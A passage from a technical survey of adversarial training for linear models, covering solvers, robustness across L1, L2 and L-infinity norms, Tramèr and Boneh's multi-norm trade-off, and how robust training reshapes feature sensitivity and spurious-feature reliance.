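The paper's printed update omits the ε in front of ‖w‖₁. Neither step can increase the worst-case error. Small residuals receive large example weights and small entries of w receive large penalties, which pushes both towards zero.

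The earlier two-example dataset, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and targets 3 and 1, shows the method at work. For ε = 0.6 the exact solution has a second weight of zero:

| Ridge regressions solved | First weight | Second weight | Total worst-case squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 10.18 |
| 2 | 1.52 | 0.39 | 9.98 |
| 3 | 1.52 | 0.30 | 9.83 |
| Limit | 1.15 | 0 | 9.31 |

Close to the solution, each round multiplies the second weight by about 2/3, so the weight approaches zero without reaching it and its penalty β_2 grows without bound. α_i also grows without bound when its residual approaches zero, as every residual does once ε is below the interpolation threshold. Mixing very large values with ordinary ones makes the ridge regression numerically unstable, and a weight or residual of exactly zero would cause a division by zero.

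Ribeiro and colleagues avoid this by replacing each a with √(a² + 10⁻²⁰), which never falls below 10⁻¹⁰. The smoothing also guarantees that the alternation converges, though to the solution of a very slightly different problem. Weights that would be exactly zero in the original problem come out as tiny nonzero numbers, so users need a cutoff to decide which weights count as zero.

The paper reports these running times in seconds, where MOSEK is a commercial solver that CVXPY can call:

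| Number of weights | CVXPY, default | CVXPY with MOSEK | Ridge method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 141.0 | 31.6 | 12.9 |
| 30,000 | 164.6 | 100.3 | 41.9 |

On the full wheat data, the ridge method finished in under five minutes, while CVXPY had not converged after a day. When both n and d are large, the paper recommends solving each ridge regression approximately, with the conjugate gradient method, because the next round will change the problem. In one test, this version came within 10⁻¹⁰ of the optimal value in 100 iterations, while plain gradient descent on the worst-case error was still 10⁻⁶ away after 10,000.

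### Solving the classification problem

For classifiers, the norm inside the loss has corners, which slow down gradient descent. The same paper replaces ε‖w‖_q with a new variable τ and minimizes the average of ℓ(m_i − τ) subject to τ ≥ ε‖w‖_q. The solution is unchanged because the loss never increases with the margin, so making τ larger than necessary cannot reduce the loss. For the logistic loss, the objective is now smooth, and only the constraint has corners.

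Each iteration takes a gradient step in w and τ and then projects the result onto the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. For L-infinity perturbations, this projection soft-thresholds the weights and raises τ. After k iterations, the guaranteed distance from the optimal loss is proportional to 1/k, or to 1/k² with momentum, which reuses part of the previous step. For gradient descent with the fast gradient sign method, the guarantee is only proportional to 1/√k, because the function it minimizes has corners.

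### Stochastic gradient descent

Large-scale training usually relies on stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example or small batch. In July 2026, Sabelli derived its exact behaviour for L2 adversarial training in high dimensions, assuming Gaussian data and a fresh example at every step. As the number of features grows, the random learning curve converges to a deterministic one described by a system of differential equations.

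For squared error and features with mean zero, adversarial training then behaves, up to constant factors, like ordinary least squares with a learning rate and a ridge penalty that both change during training. The formula for the expected worst-case error under Gaussian data shows why. Let ρ be ‖w‖₂ divided by the root-mean-square error, and let c = √(2/π), about 0.8. The gradient of the worst-case error equals 1 + cερ times the gradient of a ridge objective with penalty strength

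λ = (ε² + cε/ρ)/(1 + cερ)

For ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the multiplier is 1.08 and λ is 0.083. If a better fit raises ρ to 10, the multiplier rises to 1.80 and λ falls to 0.010. So as the model fits better, training takes larger steps relative to the ordinary gradient and regularizes less.

If ρ converges, the weights converge to the ridge regression solution for the final value of the effective penalty. That value depends on the learning rate, so the learning rate affects which model training produces as well as how quickly training converges.

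Sabelli also proves that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the adversarial solution, even though one does for ordinary least squares without noise. In ordinary least squares, the gradient for a single example contains the factor |r|, which vanishes at a perfect fit. In adversarial training, this factor becomes |r| + ε‖w‖₂, which does not vanish there, so individual updates keep changing a model that already fits perfectly. A learning rate that shrinks over time reduces these changes.

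### Signs of a badly chosen radius

If all the weights are zero, ε has reached the threshold ‖Xᵀy‖_p/‖y‖₁, and the usual remedy is a smaller radius. But if this happens at the default radius from simulated noise, the features may have no detectable linear relation to the outputs. In that case, lowering ε would only fit the model to noise.

If the training error is zero, or as close to zero as the solver's smoothing allows, ε is probably below the interpolation threshold. Unless the outputs are noise-free, it is worth trying a radius above the threshold and checking whether the validation error falls.

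## Predicting robustness to perturbations in another norm

A model trained on L-infinity perturbations may later face L2 or L1 perturbations, or random noise. For a linear model, the weights alone determine how much robustness in one norm carries over to another.

### Robust distance

The robust distance of an input is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's decision. A perturbation of size ε can move the output w·x + b towards zero by at most ε‖w‖_q, so it can reach zero once ε‖w‖_q equals |w·x + b|. In the Lp norm the robust distance is therefore

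|w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q

With weights (3, −4, 0) and an output of 0.6, the distances are 0.086 in the L-infinity norm, 0.12 in L2 and 0.15 in L1. This is why, of the three perturbations of size 0.1 tried on this classifier earlier, only the L-infinity one made the prediction wrong.

The numerator is the same in every norm, so the ratios between distances depend only on the weights:

L2 distance / L-infinity distance = ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is between 1 and √d

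L1 distance / L-infinity distance = ‖w‖₁/‖w‖∞, which is between 1 and d

Both ratios are 1 when a single feature has all the weight, and both reach their upper limits when all the weights have the same absolute value.

For a given linear classifier, the ratio between the distances to the decision boundary in two norms is the same for every input. If the L2 distance is five times the L-infinity distance, then accuracy under L2 perturbations of size 0.5 equals accuracy under L-infinity perturbations of size 0.1. Inputs also fail in the same order under every norm, starting with those whose output is closest to zero. An attacker who can choose the norm separately for each input therefore does no better than one who always uses the most damaging norm.

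The L2 distance to the decision boundary predicts robustness to random noise, because independent noise with standard deviation σ on each feature changes the output by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. If the noise is Gaussian, the probability that the decision changes depends only on the L2 distance divided by σ.

### A sparse and a dense classifier

Take an input x with one feature of value 1 and 100 features of value 0.1. Its label is +1, and its mirror image −x has the label −1. Each of the following classifiers has no intercept and gives both examples a margin of 1:

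| Weights | L-infinity distance | L2 distance | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on the first feature only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 on each of the other 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Equal mixture of these two | 0.18 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 1/11 on all 101 features | 0.11 | 1.09 | 11 |

Among classifiers with the same margins, adversarial training gives the lowest loss to the one with the smallest dual norm, which has the largest robust distance. Of the first two classifiers, the sparse one has the lower loss under L-infinity training, which penalizes the L1 norm of the weights. The dense one has the lower loss under L1 training, and the two have equal loss under L2 training.

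L2 training favors the equal mixture over either component alone. No linear classifier without an intercept can have a robust distance greater than ‖x‖_p, because a perturbation of that size moves x to the origin, where the output is zero. Here the limit is 1 in L∞, which the sparse classifier attains; 1.41 in L2, which the mixture attains; and 11 in L1, which equal weights on all 101 features attain.

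Compromises between L-infinity and L1 robustness involve large losses. The equal mixture keeps only 18% of the sparse classifier's L-infinity distance and 20% of the dense classifier's L1 distance. To keep half of the L-infinity distance, a mixture must get 8/9 of its margin from the first feature, and its L1 distance is then only 1.125.

Testing with random noise would not reveal the difference between the sparse and dense classifiers. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 changes each classifier's decision 2.3% of the time, but an L-infinity attacker can change the dense classifier's decision with a tenth of the radius needed for the sparse one.

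### When the norms do not conflict

The conflict in this example comes from combining a strong feature with many weak ones that matter only together. If all the features had the same value, equal weights would give the largest possible distance in all three norms. If the 100 weak features were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the largest possible L1 distance would be 1.1, and the sparse classifier would already reach 1.

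Robustness in one norm guarantees some robustness in the others, because a ball in one norm contains balls in the others. The L-infinity ball of radius ε contains the L2 and L1 balls of the same radius. The largest L-infinity ball inside the L2 ball of radius ε has radius ε/√d, and the largest inside the L1 ball of radius ε has radius ε/d.

These guarantees often cover too small a radius to be useful. According to *S2O* (2026), which proposes a regularizer for adversarial training, common test radii for images are 8/255 in the L-infinity norm and 128/255 in L2. A classifier that withstands the L-infinity attack is guaranteed to withstand L2 perturbations only up to 8/255, a sixteenth of the L2 test radius. At these test radii, the L2 attack on a linear classifier is harder to withstand than the L-infinity attack if ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is below 16. If the inputs are small colour images with 3,072 values,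 this ratio can be anywhere from 1 to 55.

In regression, shrinking all the weights reduces the harm from perturbations in every norm. Training in the wrong norm can therefore still help, though the model fits the data somewhat less well. Scaling a classifier's weights and intercept together does not change its robust distances, because the output and the norm of the weights scale by the same factor.

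### Defending against two norms at once

Suppose an attacker may use either an L-infinity perturbation of size up to ε_∞ or an L1 perturbation of size up to ε_1. Against a linear model, the attacker picks whichever moves the output further, so the charge on the weights is

the larger of ε_∞‖w‖₁ and ε_1‖w‖∞

The maximum of two norms is itself a norm, so the worst-case formulas still hold with this maximum in place of ε‖w‖_q, and training remains a convex problem.

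An attacker might also split the attack, using a fraction β of one budget and 1 − β of the other. Against a linear model, this is no stronger than using the more damaging budget alone. The split attack changes the output by at most β times the largest change the first full budget can cause plus 1 − β times the largest change the second can cause, and this average cannot exceed the larger of the two. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) state this result as Claim 3 of *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. An attacker who could use both budgets in full would be stronger, because the two largest changes would add.

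In the example with 101 features, let ε_∞ be 0.15 and ε_1 be 1.5. The sparse classifier fails against the L1 attack, since its L1 distance is only 1, and the dense one fails against the L-infinity attack. The equal mixture withstands either attack alone, because the L-infinity attack reduces its margin of 1 by at most 0.825 and the L1 attack by at most 0.75. It would fail if the attacker could use both budgets in full at once.

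No classifier can be robust to both an L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.2 and an L1 attack with a budget of 2. The L-infinity attack can change the 100 weak features of x from 0.1 to −0.1. The L1 attack can change the first feature of −x from −1 to 1. Both perturbed inputs then have a first feature of 1 and weak features of −0.1, but one should be labelled +1 and the other −1.

### Tramèr and Boneh's theorem

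Tramèr and Boneh proved that the same conflict can affect a whole distribution of data. They credit Demontis and colleagues with an earlier analysis of the trade-off between dual norms in linear classifiers. Their theorem covers every classifier, linear or not, on data of the following kind:

- The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
- One strong feature, x_0, equals y with probability p_0 (at least 1/2) and −y otherwise.
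- The d weak features are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1 and mean yη, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

With α = 2 and 10,000 weak features, η is 0.02. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sign of their sum is correct 97.7% of the time.

Theorem 1 covers L-infinity perturbations of size 2η and L1 perturbations of size 2. Every classifier's error rates under the two attacks average at least 1/2, which is the average for a classifier that always answers +1.

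The proof needs only one perturbation from each attack. The L-infinity attack can subtract 2yη from every weak feature, which gives the weak features the distribution of the opposite label. The L1 attack can do the same to the strong feature by reversing the sign of x_0, which uses exactly its budget. A positive example after the L-infinity perturbation therefore has the same distribution as a negative example after the L1 perturbation. Any classifier labels the same fraction of both groups positive, which is correct for the first group and wrong for the second, so its accuracies on the two groups add up to 1. The same is true with the labels exchanged, so its overall accuracies under these two perturbations also add up to exactly 1.

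The perturbation that reverses all the weak features has an Lr norm of 2αd^(1/r − 1/2). As d grows, this norm shrinks towards zero for r above 2, stays constant for r = 2, and grows without limit for r below 2. For large d, the weak features are therefore fragile under L-infinity perturbations and very robust under L1 perturbations.

Theorem 1 depends on radii large enough to reverse each kind of feature completely. At other radii, a non-linear classifier can sometimes succeed where every linear one fails. In Theorem 11, Tramèr and Boneh set α to 2, p_0 to 0.977, the L-infinity radius to 1.5η and the L1 radius to 3, with at least 200 weak features. Their classifier takes the sign of

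3·sign(x_0) + (2/√d)(x_1 + … + x_d)

Because only the sign of x_0 matters, pushing x_0 far past zero does no more damage than pushing it slightly past. The L1 attacker has to use the rest of the budget on the weak features, where it has little effect.

The paper puts this classifier's error at no more than 35% when the attacker can choose either norm. That figure is calculated for an L1 attacker that changes x_0 by 2 units, but just over 1 unit is enough to change its sign. Using the remainder on weak features raises the error to about 37% when d is 200, which is still well below 50%.

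An attacker who splits the budgets defeats every classifier on these data. Two thirds of the L-infinity budget removes the average difference between the classes in the weak features, and a third of the L1 budget sets x_0 to zero, so the perturbed input contains no information about the label. Since splitting the budgets gives the attacker no advantage against a linear model, no linear classifier can get below 50% error even when the attacker must choose one norm.

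Tramèr and Boneh caution that such distributions are much simpler than real data and need not show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

### Neural networks and several norms

A neural network can be approximated locally by a linear model, with the gradient of the output with respect to the input in place of w. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives the dual-norm attack from this approximation.

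In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes. They used an L-infinity radius of 4/255 and an L1 radius of 2000/255, or about 7.8. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test images that each network still classified correctly under attack:

| Training | L-infinity attack | L1 attack | Worse of the two for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
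| L-infinity | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| L1 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Worse of the two for each image | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

As in the linear example, each network did best against the attack it had trained on. Training on both attacks gave the best combined result, 61.1%, but this is below the 66.2% that would be possible if increasing robustness in one norm did not reduce robustness in the other.

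Training against L1 perturbations also gave some robustness to L-infinity perturbations. The L1 ball used in training contains L-infinity balls only up to a radius of 0.65/255, yet the L1-trained network withstood the L-infinity attack at 4/255 on more than half of the images. The guarantee from nested balls therefore greatly underestimates the network's robustness here.

The last column fits another prediction of the linear model. If images fail in the same order under both attacks, the combined accuracy should equal the lower of the two separate accuracies, and in this table it is never more than 1.4 points below. Splitting the budgets between the two norms lowered the last network's accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. When the researchers combined L-infinity perturbations with small rotations and shifts of the image, splitting cut accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0%. Their theory also predicts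 this larger drop, because a rotation changes each image differently and the argument about averaging charges does not apply.

Results were worse on MNIST. Separate networks, each trained against one type of attack, reached 91.1% accuracy against L-infinity attacks, 78.5% against L1 and 71.8% against L2, but the best single network reached only 52.4% against all three. The L1-trained network had 0% accuracy under L-infinity attack. The L-infinity-trained network had 12.1% accuracy under L1 attack, no better than a network with standard training.

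Part of the problem on MNIST has no counterpart in linear models. The L-infinity-trained network had learned to ignore pixel changes below a threshold of about 0.3. An L1 attack can push a few pixels past the threshold, but below it the gradient doesn't indicate which pixels to change. A gradient-based L1 attack therefore left the network with 66.9% accuracy, while an attack that uses no gradients reduced it to 15.0%. Networks trained on all three norms also learned to ignore small pixel changes, so their training partly rewarded making the gradient less useful to attacks.

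*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) suggested that Tramèr and Boneh's accuracies might fall if the attacks restarted from several random points. However, Tramèr and Boneh reported using 20 restarts for the gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10.

### Later work on multi-norm robustness

Progress since 2019 has been modest when the network and radii stay the same. *S2O* compares training methods on one CIFAR-10 network under L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks together, with an L1 radius of 12 throughout. When the L-infinity and L2 radii are 2/255 and 0.5, Tramèr and Boneh's method reaches 56.4% accuracy and the best newer method reaches 59.9%. When those radii are 8/255 and 1.5, the corresponding accuracies are 35.6% and 37.5%.

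The combined accuracy in that comparison again stays within 0.1 points of the lowest single-norm accuracy. At the larger radii, for example, the best method scores 43.4% under L-infinity, 37.6% under L2, 52.6% under L1 and 37.5% under all three. Almost every image classified correctly under the hardest attack is also classified correctly under the other two, as it would be with a linear classifier. The best CIFAR-10 result in *RAMP* (2024) is similar, with a combined accuracy of 53.3% and a lowest single-norm accuracy of 54.7%.

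Testing in only one norm can still be very misleading. *Auto-ART* (2026) evaluated ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. On average, their robustness was 23.5 percentage points lower in their worst norm than in L-infinity. For models trained on L-infinity perturbations, L1 attacks were consistently the most damaging. The linear theory predicts this weakness to L1 attacks, since L-infinity training limits the L1 norm of the gradient but can leave a few large entries for an L1 attack to exploit. However, any of the attacks would be the most damaging if its radius were large enough.

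Rankings also depend on the radius within a single norm. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found that changing the L2 radius moved 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places. They recommend comparing accuracy over the whole range of radii.

*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) fine-tuned a network on one type of attack at a time and directly measured the change in robustness to every type. In total, the losses in robustness outweighed the gains. Some of the attacks were natural corruptions of the image. Training on these tended to reduce robustness to Lp attacks, but training on Lp attacks usually improved robustness to the corruptions.

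The conflict also appears when researchers prove robustness instead of testing it with attacks. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) note in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* that a network with proven L-infinity robustness may have none in L2, and vice versa. Their joint training raised proven robustness across several norms to 32.0% on MNIST and 25.8% on CIFAR-10.

The form of the L1 attack tests the linear picture in more detail. Against a linear model, the best L1 perturbation changes only the feature with the largest weight. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (October 2026) limited how much an L1 attack could change any single input value. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, the limit reduced the median largest change from 0.31 to 0.06 and raised the effective number of changed values from 37 to 90, while the total size of the attack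 stayed about the same. Concentrating the change on a few values therefore brings little advantage on this network, as one would expect if many gradient entries are nearly as large as the largest.

For networks trained on L-infinity perturbations, one L1 attack succeeded only when it was allowed to make large changes to individual input coordinates. The linear theory would suggest this if the networks' gradients are sparser. But a second L1 attack succeeded on the same networks even when such changes weren't allowed, so the first result may reflect the attack algorithm more than the network.

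### Mismatched norms in regression

In regression, the dual norm of the weights largely determines the damage once the ordinary error is small. Ribeiro and Schön show that the worst-case mean squared error always lies between

MSE + ε²‖w‖_q² and twice that amount

where MSE is the ordinary mean squared error. A model can therefore become more accurate and more vulnerable at the same time, if adding features reduces the first term and increases the second.

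They illustrate this with many weak features. Let y have mean 0 and variance 1, and let each of the d features equal (y + noise)/√d, with independent noise of variance 1. (The paper's formula inverts this scaling.) Giving every feature the weight 1/√d averages out the noise and leaves a mean squared error of 1/d. The L2 norm of these weights is 1 for any d, but their L1 norm is √d.

With 10,000 features, the ordinary error is 0.0001. L2 perturbations of radius 0.01 raise it to about 0.0004. L-infinity perturbations of the same radius raise it to about 1.02, which is slightly worse than predicting 0 every time.

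Training can produce such weights by itself. When the number of features d exceeds the number of examples n, least squares is often solved with the minimum-L2-norm interpolator. For features with unit variance and no preferred direction, Ribeiro and Schön prove that the interpolator's L2 norm falls roughly like √(n/d) as features are added. Its L1 norm is about 0.8√d times its L2 norm, so the L1 norm does not fall. The L1 result relies on a conjecture that they support with simulations. The factor of 0.8 is plausible because it matches the value for a vector with independent Gaussian entries, √(2/π).

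Whether the L-infinity error grows with d depends on how the perturbation radius scales relative to the size of the inputs. The L2 length of an input with unit-variance features grows like √d, while its largest entry grows only like √(log d) for Gaussian features. If we rescale the inputs to keep their L2 length constant, the weights grow by a factor of √d to compensate. The interpolator's L2 norm then levels off, its L1 norm grows like √d, and the worst-case squared error under L-infinity perturbations of fixed radius grows linearly with d. If we instead keep the largest entry roughly constant, the L1 norm grows only like √(log d).

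Ribeiro and Schön point out that influential examples of fragile high-dimensional models combine, often implicitly, L-infinity attacks with a radius that scales like the L2 length of the input. Much of the fragility in those examples arises because the attacker's relative budget grows as features are added.

The problem also appeared in simulations where the features were noisy measurements of 20 hidden variables. With L2 lengths held constant, adding features lowered both the ordinary error and the error under L2 attack, while the error under L-infinity attack increased. The 2023 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues gives a matching bound for minimum-L2-norm interpolators, under which the extra error from an L-infinity attack can grow like √d.

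The lasso and L-infinity adversarial training, which both penalize the L1 norm of the weights, kept that norm from growing with the number of features. Under ridge regression, it grew at every penalty strength that Ribeiro and Schön tried. It also grew under L2 adversarial training, unless the radius was large enough to set all the weights to zero. However, this comparison held the penalty strengths and radii fixed as features were added, and the lasso's weights eventually shrank to zero. A model with zero weights ignores its inputs and is therefore perfectly robust, so robustness alone overstates the lasso's success here.

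### Adding a dual-norm penalty to adversarial training

Adversarial training already charges for the dual norm, but an additional penalty can still improve it. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, studied which norm this penalty should use. They considered linear classifiers with Gaussian inputs, independent features and labels from a noisy linear rule. The training objective was the adversarial loss plus

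λ(|w_1|^r + … + |w_d|^r)

with λ tuned for each r. They derived exact formulas for the error on new data as n and d grow in a fixed ratio.

The formulas split the error under attack into the ordinary error and the boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right until the attacker perturbs them. For L-infinity attacks, the L1 penalty (r = 1) did better than the L2 penalty (r = 2) when the attack was strong and the ratio of examples to features, n/d, was low. The advantage came from the boundary error, because only r = 1 made it approach zero as n/d approached zero. The ordinary error remains high with so few examples, so the L1 penalty mainly prevents the attack from making a poor classifier worse.

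A general bound in the same paper helps explain why the amount of data and the attack radius matter. It limits the gap between training and test error under attack by a sum of terms, one of which is proportional to ε/√n times the largest dual norm that the penalty allows. This term matters most when ε is large and n is small.

The researchers expected the L2 penalty to be best for these Gaussian data when there was no attack. With as many examples as features, they found that the best r moved smoothly from 2 towards 1 as the radius of the L-infinity attack increased. At intermediate radii, an r between 1 and 2 gave a lower error under attack than either the L1 or the L2 penalty. So the dual of the attack norm is not always the best choice for the extra penalty, even when the attack norm is known.

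## Predicting which input directions stay sensitive

Moving a linear model's input a distance t along a unit vector e changes the output by t(w·e), where w is the weight vector, so moving it at right angles to w has no effect. Adversarial training reduces these sensitivities unequally, and which ones remain depends on the dual norm and on how the data vary.

### The worst-case error for Gaussian data

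With unlimited data, we can study the penalty without the accidents of a particular sample. Suppose the features are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and the output is w*·x plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, where w* is the vector of true weights. A model with weights w then has the mean squared error

MSE = (w − w*)·Σ(w − w*) + σ²

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, prove in their Theorem 1 that Lp perturbations of radius ε raise the expected squared error to

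(1 − 2/π) MSE + (√(2/π) √MSE + ε‖w‖_q)²

The residual r is Gaussian, so |r| has mean √(2/π)√MSE and variance (1 − 2/π)MSE. A worst-case perturbation increases every |r| by ε‖w‖_q, which raises the mean but doesn't change the variance. The formula is the variance plus the square of the new mean. Expanding the square gives the expression used earlier to compare L2 training with ridge regression, now for any norm. Moayeri and colleagues build on a similar result for the L2 norm in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020).

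The loss is convex in w. The MSE term pulls the solution toward the true weights w*, and the norm term pulls it toward zero. The choice of norm determines which parts of w* the solution loses.

### L2 training shrinks low-variance directions

For L2 perturbations, the gradient of this loss is a multiple of the gradient of a ridge objective, as in the analysis of stochastic gradient descent. With c = √(2/π), the ridge penalty has strength

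κ = (ε² + cε√MSE/‖w‖₂) / (1 + cε‖w‖₂/√MSE)

Setting the gradient to zero gives Σ(w − w*) + κw = 0, and therefore

w = (Σ + κI)⁻¹ Σw*

where I is the identity matrix. Here κ depends on the solution as well as on ε. Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, obtained this form for the noise-free case.

The matrix acts separately on each principal direction of the data, meaning each eigenvector of Σ. If the inputs have variance v along such a direction, the solution keeps a fraction v/(v + κ) of the true weight there. With κ = 1:

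| Variance along the direction | Standard deviation | Fraction of the true weight kept |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 99% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1% |

A perturbation of size 1 is a tenth of a standard deviation along the first direction and ten standard deviations along the third. A weight on the third direction therefore has little effect on ordinary predictions but lets an attacker change them a lot. High-variance directions stay sensitive if the true weights w* are nonzero along them. Where w* is zero, the learned weight remains zero whatever the variance.

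If all input directions have the same variance, L2 training shrinks w* without changing its direction. The model becomes less sensitive overall, but its relative sensitivities to different input directions stay the same.

### How the radius sets the cutoff

Finding the exact value of κ requires solving an equation, but *Precise Accuracy / Robustness Tradeoffs in Regression* (Dohmatob and Scetbon, 2024) shows that κ = ε² is optimal up to a constant factor. For Gaussian data, this factor is at most 1 + c, or about 1.8, because the cross term in the worst-case error, 2cε‖w‖₂√MSE, is at most c(MSE + ε²‖w‖₂²). The worst-case error therefore lies between the ridge objective, MSE + ε²‖w‖₂², and 1.8 times that objective.

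As a rule of thumb, a near-optimal robust model keeps more than half of the true weight along each direction whose standard deviation exceeds ε, and less than half along each of the others.

The exact κ can differ from ε², partly because κ depends on the noise. If the true weight is 1 along each of the three directions in the table and the noise has standard deviation 1, a radius of 0.99 gives κ = 1. Without noise, a radius of 1.87 gives κ = 1.

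Xing and colleagues also found two thresholds in the noise-free case. For these three directions, L2 training leaves the true weights unchanged up to a radius of 0.14 and sets them all to zero from 12.5 onwards. The lower threshold exists because the worst-case loss has a corner where the fit is perfect, which is also why interpolation occurs on a finite dataset. Any noise in the outputs rounds off this corner, so every positive radius shrinks the weights somewhat.

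The ridge form also holds when the adversary perturbs the data distribution as a whole instead of each example separately. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) derives it for Wasserstein perturbations of order 2, which turn L-infinity regression into the square-root lasso. With L2 perturbations, the paper's equations reduce to κ = ε√MSE/‖w‖₂. This result holds without a Gaussian assumption, because the worst-case error depends on the residuals only through their mean square.

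Dohmatob and Scetbon also ask when the true weights w* are fragile. They assume that the variance along the k-th principal direction falls like k^(−β), with β above 1, and that the squared true weight falls like k^(−δ). If δ is above 1, the true weights are about as robust as any linear model can be. If δ is below 1, the norm of w* grows without limit as directions are added, and most of it comes from low-variance directions that barely affect the predictions. An accurate model must then keep weights that a robust model would shrink. They roughly estimate δ from published measurements of kernel regression as 0.04 for MNIST and 0.16 for Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, which would put both in the fragile range.

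For linear classifiers, the conflict between robustness and accuracy also varies by input direction. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) found in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* that some directions can be defended without losing accuracy.

### L-infinity training removes weak coordinates

L-infinity training replaces ‖w‖₂ by the L1 norm, which has a corner wherever a single weight is zero. If the features are uncorrelated and feature j has variance v_j, the solution is

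w_j = sign(w*_j) · max(|w*_j| − τ/v_j, 0)

where τ is the same for all features. It equals the expression for κ multiplied by the norm of the weights, with the L1 norm in place of the L2 norm throughout.

The model keeps a feature only if v_j|w*_j|, the size of the feature's covariance with the output, exceeds τ. It can therefore drop a feature with a large variance if the true weight is small enough, whereas under L2 training variance alone determines which directions stay sensitive. The model becomes completely insensitive to the features it drops, so an attacker can affect the output only through the rest.

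An example from Dohmatob and Scetbon shows why dropping features helps. The features are independent with variance 1, and the true weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With 10,000 features and no noise, the L1 norm of w* is about 9.8, most of it from the many small weights. An L-infinity perturbation of radius 0.1 gives the true model a squared error of 0.96. Keeping only the ten largest weights raises the ordinary error from 0 to 0.10 but lowers the error under attack to 0.32.

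### Rotating the inputs

Rotating a vector doesn't change its L2 length, so if we rotate the inputs and train again, the L2 solution rotates with them and makes the same predictions. An L-infinity ball is a cube aligned with the coordinate axes, so rotating the inputs changes both the allowed perturbations and the solution.

Take two independent features with variance 1, true weights (1, 0.3), noise of standard deviation 1 and a radius of 0.4. We train once on these features and once on their scaled difference and sum, (x_1 − x_2)/√2 and (x_1 + x_2)/√2, which amounts to a 45-degree rotation. Converting the second set of weights back to the original features gives:

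| Training | Weights from the original features | Weights from the rotated features |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | (0.64, 0.19) | (0.64, 0.19) |
| L-infinity | (0.61, 0) | (0.44, 0.30) |

L-infinity training on the original features removes all sensitivity to x_2, while training on the rotated features leaves it unchanged and shrinks only the sensitivity to x_1. The rotated true weights, 0.49 and 0.92, are both large enough to stay nonzero after soft-thresholding, which subtracts the same amount from each. Their difference, which determines the weight on x_2, therefore does not change.

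The same contrast holds for ordinary penalties. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) points out that learning with an L2 penalty is unaffected by any rotation of the features, while learning with an L1 penalty is unaffected by reordering them but not by rotations in general. *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) shows that with an L1 penalty, the number of examples logistic regression needs grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features. It also proves a lower bound on the number of examples needed by rotationally invariant methods, which cannot exploit the fact that the irrelevant directions line up with the axes.

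To predict which directions an L-infinity model will respond to, we need to know the coordinates in which the perturbation bound applies, which for images are normally the pixels. For L2 training, the covariance matrix and the true weights are enough.

### Why robust models use spurious features

In the cases so far, adversarial training only removed sensitivity, but when features are correlated, it can also create sensitivity to features that the true model ignores. Moayeri and colleagues distinguish core features, which determine the output, from spurious features, which are correlated with core features but have zero weight in the true model.

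In a model with one core feature and one spurious feature, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between them, the true weights are (1, 0). The principal directions are the sum of the two features, with variance 1.9, and their difference, with variance 0.1. Setting the spurious weight to zero requires equal amounts of both directions. L2 training with κ = 1 keeps 66% of the sum direction but only 9% of the difference direction, which gives weights of 0.37 on the core feature and 0.28 on the spurious one. The penalty removes most of the difference direction because the two features seldom differ much in the training data, so that direction has low variance.

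As long as the features stay correlated, the resulting robust model is better than one restricted to the core feature. Without noise, its ordinary squared error is 0.15, while the restricted model, again with κ = 1, has a weight of 0.5 and an error of 0.25. If the features become uncorrelated at test time, the error of the model using both features rises to 0.47, while the restricted model's error stays at 0.25.

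Moayeri and colleagues explain the effect as a game between the model and the attacker. If the model uses only core features, the attacker can apply the whole perturbation budget to them, so the model benefits from also using the unperturbed spurious features. The attacker must then divide the budget between the two kinds. This argument applies to L1 and L2 attacks. An L-infinity attacker can change every feature by the full ε at once, so each feature added to the model gives the attacker another one to perturb by that amount.

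### The five-feature model

To measure these effects, Moayeri and colleagues minimized the population loss for a model with two core and three spurious features. They built the features from five independent standard Gaussian variables, g_1 to g_5:

- The core features are g_1 + g_2/2 and g_1/2 + g_2.
- The spurious features are η(g_1 + g_2) + g_j, for j = 3, 4 and 5.

Each feature was then rescaled to variance 1. The output is the sum of the core features plus noise with standard deviation 0.1. The parameter η controls how strongly the spurious features correlate with the core ones; at η = 0.5, the correlation between a core and a spurious feature is 0.55.

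Reliance on spurious features here means their share of the sum of squared weights. This share rose with the radius under L1 and L2 training but stayed at zero under L-infinity training.

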